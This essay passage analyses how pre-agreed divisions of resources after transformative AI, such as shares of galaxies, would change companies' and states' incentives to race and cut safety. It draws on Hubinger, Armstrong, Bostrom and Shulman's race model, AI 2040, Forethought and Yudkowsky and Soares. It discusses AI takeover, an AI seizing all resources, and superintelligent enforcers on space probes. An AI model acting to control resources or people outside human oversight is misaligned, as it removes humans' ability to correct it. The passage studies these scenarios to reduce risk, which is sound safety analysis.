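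To see how strong that effect could be, suppose *n* equally capable companies divide their effort between gaining control of AI and making it safe. Each company's share of resources equals its fraction of all the effort spent on control. The chance that AI turns out safe equals the fraction of the companies' combined effort that goes into safety, and if AI isn't safe, everyone gets nothing. Each company then does best to spend (*n* − 1)/*n* of its effort on control, provided the others do the same.

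With two companies, each puts half of its effort into gaining control, AI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe, and each company can expect a quarter of all resources. If they had agreed beforehand to take half each, neither could gain by seeking control, so they would put all their effort into safety and each could expect half of all resources. With five companies and no agreement, the chance that AI is safe falls to 20 per cent. Real companies also make AI safer for commercial reasons, so these figures exaggerate the problem, but Hubinger's basic point seems right.

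Under **equal shares for everyone alive**, winning the race wouldn't give anyone a larger share. Hubinger worries instead that people would have more like-minded children and spread their ideals as widely as possible. Spreading ideals is a fairly harmless way to compete.

Hubinger comes closest to endorsing **the judgement of an aligned AI**, which would control all resources and do as much good as possible with them, without favouring people now alive. He thinks this creates no perverse incentives, but no useful ones either, and that people might not agree to it. One reader argued that selfish people would have a strong incentive to stop anyone from building such an AI, because it might decide to use their matter for something better.

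The last rule divides resources according to **how much good each person did**, as the AI later assesses it. Hubinger thinks this gives people the best incentives, but someone who did a great deal of good before the transition might do terrible things with a galaxy. He would prefer to combine this rule with the AI's own judgement. Another reader suggested that whoever wanted the best future would give up part of it to reward the people who helped bring it about.

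People might not receive these rewards. A government that awards a prize for an invention also encourages the next inventor, but the transition to transformative AI happens only once. Afterwards, an AI that cared only about doing good would achieve nothing by rewarding people for their past actions. The incentive therefore works only if people expect the AI, or whoever instructs it, to keep the promise anyway.

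### Rewarding success also rewards gambling

A reader of Hubinger's post pointed out a more serious problem. Suppose a man's project has a 10 per cent chance of saving the world and will otherwise kill everyone. If he holds back, somebody else has a 15 per cent chance of saving the world, and otherwise everyone dies. He should hold back, but if whoever saves the world gets more than one and a half times a bystander's share, his expected share is larger if he presses ahead, and nobody will be left to punish him if he fails.

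An even smaller reward would justify a smaller risk. If pressing ahead lowered the chance of survival from 15 per cent to 14, a reward 8 per cent larger than a bystander's share would be enough to tempt someone to do it.

The reader thought that perfect incentives would require terrible punishments after the transition for people who had been reckless. Another commenter objected that nobody should set out to make someone's life as bad as possible, and suggested giving everyone one unit of influence and reducing it by the share of "timelines" (the parallel histories that exist under one interpretation of quantum physics) their actions had destroyed. Someone whose actions killed everyone in two-thirds of timelines would keep a third of a unit.

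But when an engineer puts the chance of disaster at 80 per cent, she normally means that her method is probably flawed, not that the outcome is random like a coin toss. The method would either fail in nearly every timeline or succeed in nearly every one. If she is still alive to claim a reward, her method was probably sound, so she would lose almost nothing for having gambled.

The same reader proposed two fixes. The first is to judge people by the results they had good reason to expect. The man in the example would then lose influence for lowering the chance of survival from 15 to 10 per cent, even if his project succeeded. Laws against dangerous driving similarly punish drivers even if they hit nobody. But the AI would have to work out what each person believed and what evidence they had, and people who knew this would be careful about what they wrote down.

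The other fix is to cap rewards, so that someone among the most helpful 1 per cent gets about as much as the person who saves the world. A researcher who can earn the maximum by helping a safer project would then get no extra reward for starting a riskier one of her own. The cap does less to deter someone who can qualify for the maximum only by starting a risky project.

*AI 2040*'s plan to reserve a tenth of space for people who behaved altruistically faces the same difficulty, and a lot depends on how many people qualify. If the Milky Way has 200 billion stars and eight billion people share nine-tenths of them equally, each gets 22.5. The reserve would add the following:

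| People who qualify | Extra stars each | Total compared with an ordinary share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20,000 | 890 times |
| 80 million (1% of people) | 250 | 12 times |
| 4 billion (half of people) | 5 | 1.2 times |

A prize for only a million people might persuade some people to change careers, but it would also make the reckless project look very attractive to the man if it won him a place among the million. A prize for half of humanity would have neither effect. The critic who opposes *AI 2040*'s permanent inequality doubts that any such reserve would change behaviour much. The critic argues that people who fear ending up at the bottom will accumulate wealth rather than be good and hope for a prize, and that others will find ways to look altruistic. This is persuasive if wealth can also buy claims on space, because having money is safer than relying on a future judge's good opinion.

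### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety when *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, the chance that its AI will not cause a disaster. Each also has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so a less capable team can compensate by taking more risk.

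In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a safe AI. They call *e* enmity, and it ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind which team builds a safe AI, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε:

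1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Beating a rival to the finish is worth *se* to it, because it expects *s* if it wins and *s*(1 − *e*) if the rival does.
3. It would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those the extra risk costs it ε.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, so *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = μ/(*en*),

or complete safety if that figure is above 1. More teams and more enmity both make the race more dangerous.

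Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. They don't discuss dividing resources, but their formula can be used to estimate the effect of a guaranteed share. Suppose there are two teams, μ is 0.5, and the loser is guaranteed a fraction *g* of all resources. If both teams value resources in proportion to the amount they get, then enmity is *e* = 1 − *g*/(1 − *g*). The last column instead assumes that the teams dislike risk and value resources by the square root of the amount.

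| Loser's share | Enmity (proportional) | Safety (proportional) | Safety (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 25% | 25% |
| 10% | 0.89 | 28% | 38% |
| 25% | 0.67 | 38% | 59% |
| One-third | 0.50 | 50% | 85% |
| 40% | 0.33 | 75% | 100% |
| Half | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Giving losers a token share does little for safety unless the teams are risk-averse. If two teams value resources in proportion to the amount they receive, they choose complete safety only when the loser gets at least 43 per cent. This is harder to achieve with more teams. With five, safety starts at only 10 per cent, and complete safety would require giving each of the four losers almost 20 per cent and the winner less than 22 per cent.

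The teams also have to believe the promise. If both think there is an even chance that the winner will hand over the promised third, safety is 31 per cent rather than 50, so most of the promise's safety benefit disappears.

### What the teams know about each other

The results change when teams know more. For two teams with μ at 0.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
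|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (loser gets nothing) | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 (loser gets a third) | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.1 (loser gets 47%) | 0% | 70% | 19% |

In the middle column, even nearly equal shares barely reduce the danger. A team that knows it is weak will rarely win, so it risks little by cutting safety. A slightly stronger team then has to cut its own safety to stay ahead, and so on up to the strongest. When all capabilities are public, the leader only has to stay ahead of the runner-up. Its safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, so a lead of 0.1 gives 10 per cent safety at full enmity but complete safety at an enmity of 0.1.

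In this example, sharing resources almost equally works much better if the teams can also see how far ahead the leader is. Inspections alone leave the chance of disaster at full enmity unchanged at 83 per cent.

The model assumes that any team can achieve complete safety by going slowly, which may be false. It also leaves out everyone outside the race. Armstrong and colleagues note that a fuller version could let enmity differ between teams, make information about capability uncertain, or have the race unfold over time.

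Enmity may also have little to do with resources. The AI Futures Project guesses that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand the dangers and carry on anyway, perhaps because they consider themselves the lesser evil. A guaranteed galaxy would not reassure someone who fears what a rival would do with the other galaxies. They would need some say over the rival's AI. A commenter on *On owning galaxies* suspects a simpler motive, that being a trillionaire is nothing compared with ruling everything. A fixed share wouldn't satisfy an executive who felt that way either.

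### The scramble before the cut-off date

Discussing a division could start a race. If people expect to keep whatever they hold on a certain date, they will try to hold as much as possible by then. The critic of *AI 2040* expects them to take reckless bets, cut corners and oppose any safety measure that might delay their gains, and already sees signs of this in jokes about escaping a permanent underclass. The scenario's supplement on space also acknowledges that if people expected to divide the future according to bargaining power, they would spend the intelligence explosion competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk.

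Suppose governments announce that in five years they will divide outer space among AI companies by size. Two equal companies are each doubling in size every year, and one of them pauses for six months of safety testing just before the count. Its share falls from 50 per cent to 41, so it permanently loses 9 per cent of outer space, whereas without the announcement it would have lost only some sales.

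Governments could base shares on something that people can't quickly increase, such as the number of humans alive. They could also use a cutoff date that has already passed, as Drexler suggested for births. For example, if they divided resources according to wealth or company size at the end of the previous year, nobody could gain by rushing. But a company that was small last year and expects to win next year would fight such a rule.

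Leaving space unallocated would invite the same wasteful race as homesteading. In *A nightwatchman on every probe*, Forethought worries that settlers would burn energy to arrive first. A probe travelling at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light needs about three and a half times as much energy as one at 99 per cent, but it would reach a galaxy 2.5 million light-years away less than 1 per cent sooner. That is a poor use of energy unless a rival is on the way, when arriving first may decide who owns the galaxy.

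Forethought proposes that every probe carry a superintelligent AI that enforces a short list of rules, including limits on racing. The AI would stay more powerful than anyone in the new colony and let further probes leave only if they carried a copy of it. This might prevent a race between settlers, but someone would first have to build the AI and write its rules, and the chance to do so would be another reason to win the race on Earth.

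States could also try to reassure one another without discussing shares. In *How to Make the Future Better*, Forethought recommends guarantees of national sovereignty after transformative AI, so that other countries feel less need to build it themselves. It adds that some ways of preventing one country from dominating the rest, such as giving other democracies a larger role in making chips, could contribute to an arms race if governments handle them badly.

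### Advice to leave the question alone

*Aligned to whom?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the strongest warning. The book argues that a rush to build superintelligence would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares advise world leaders to separate the question of whether to build it from what to do with it, and to deal with the first question now.

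Yudkowsky and Soares say the second question is a trap because it encourages people to think of superintelligence as a prize for whoever builds it. They call it "a suicide button, and not a genie in a lamp". They say leaders who must discuss its use should avoid any proposal that would encourage others to race or to break an agreement. They think coherent extrapolated volition, applied to all living people, would meet that condition, but they don't want arguments about it to delay a halt. They want a treaty on human survival to cover nothing else.

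In the race model's terms, they want to convince the teams that nobody can currently build a safe AI. If *s* is close to zero whatever anyone does, the winner gets nothing, and no division of resources can make racing worthwhile. This belief would stop a race more reliably than guaranteed shares, because it would deter even a government that wanted supremacy. But they would have to convince every serious competitor, and many of them plainly expect to succeed.

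The advice not to combine a halt to AI development and the division of space in one treaty is sound even for people who think the danger is smaller. China might accept a halt but refuse the share of space that the United States offered, and a treaty that required both could fail needlessly. But AI companies and their investors already have the prize in mind, and will still have it in mind if the subject is avoided. A promise that nobody will gain a larger share by winning would at least not add to the temptation to race.

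*AI 2040* mostly follows this order, with the deal on chips first and the division of galaxies later. According to *Introducing Plan A*, its forecasters think China would agree partly because it is losing the race and would welcome an enforced tie. They estimate that the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. Under the deal, both sides raise the limit on AI capabilities at the same rate.

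### What a settlement can do for alignment

Aligning an AI involves deciding whom it should serve and getting it to serve them. A settlement helps with the first task. Engineers on a joint project would know whose wishes to include and how much weight to give them, and outsiders could compare the AI's instructions with a public agreement. Rival companies might also share safety methods more freely if they could no longer lose their share by helping a competitor.

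Agreeing on shares in advance doesn't help engineers get an AI to follow the agreement. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that nobody can yet give an AI any particular goal. If that's right, "divide the stars equally" is no easier to instil than "give them all to one company". Hubinger thinks resources are likely to be divided by ownership, or equally among the living, only if alignment partly succeeds. If it failed completely, nobody would get anything, and if it succeeded completely, he expects the AI to find a better arrangement. He therefore thinks even selfish people should often care most about avoiding disaster.

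Fixed shares give everyone a reason to want safer AI. If there is a 40 per cent chance that AI will honour the agreement, a party promised half of all resources can expect 20 per cent of them on average. It can't enlarge its share, but raising the chance to 80 per cent would double what it expects to get.

But safety benefits everyone, so each party would rather somebody else paid for it. The companies in the earlier example could put their effort only into control or safety, whereas real companies could keep the money instead. An agreement on shares would therefore also have to specify how much each party must spend on safety.
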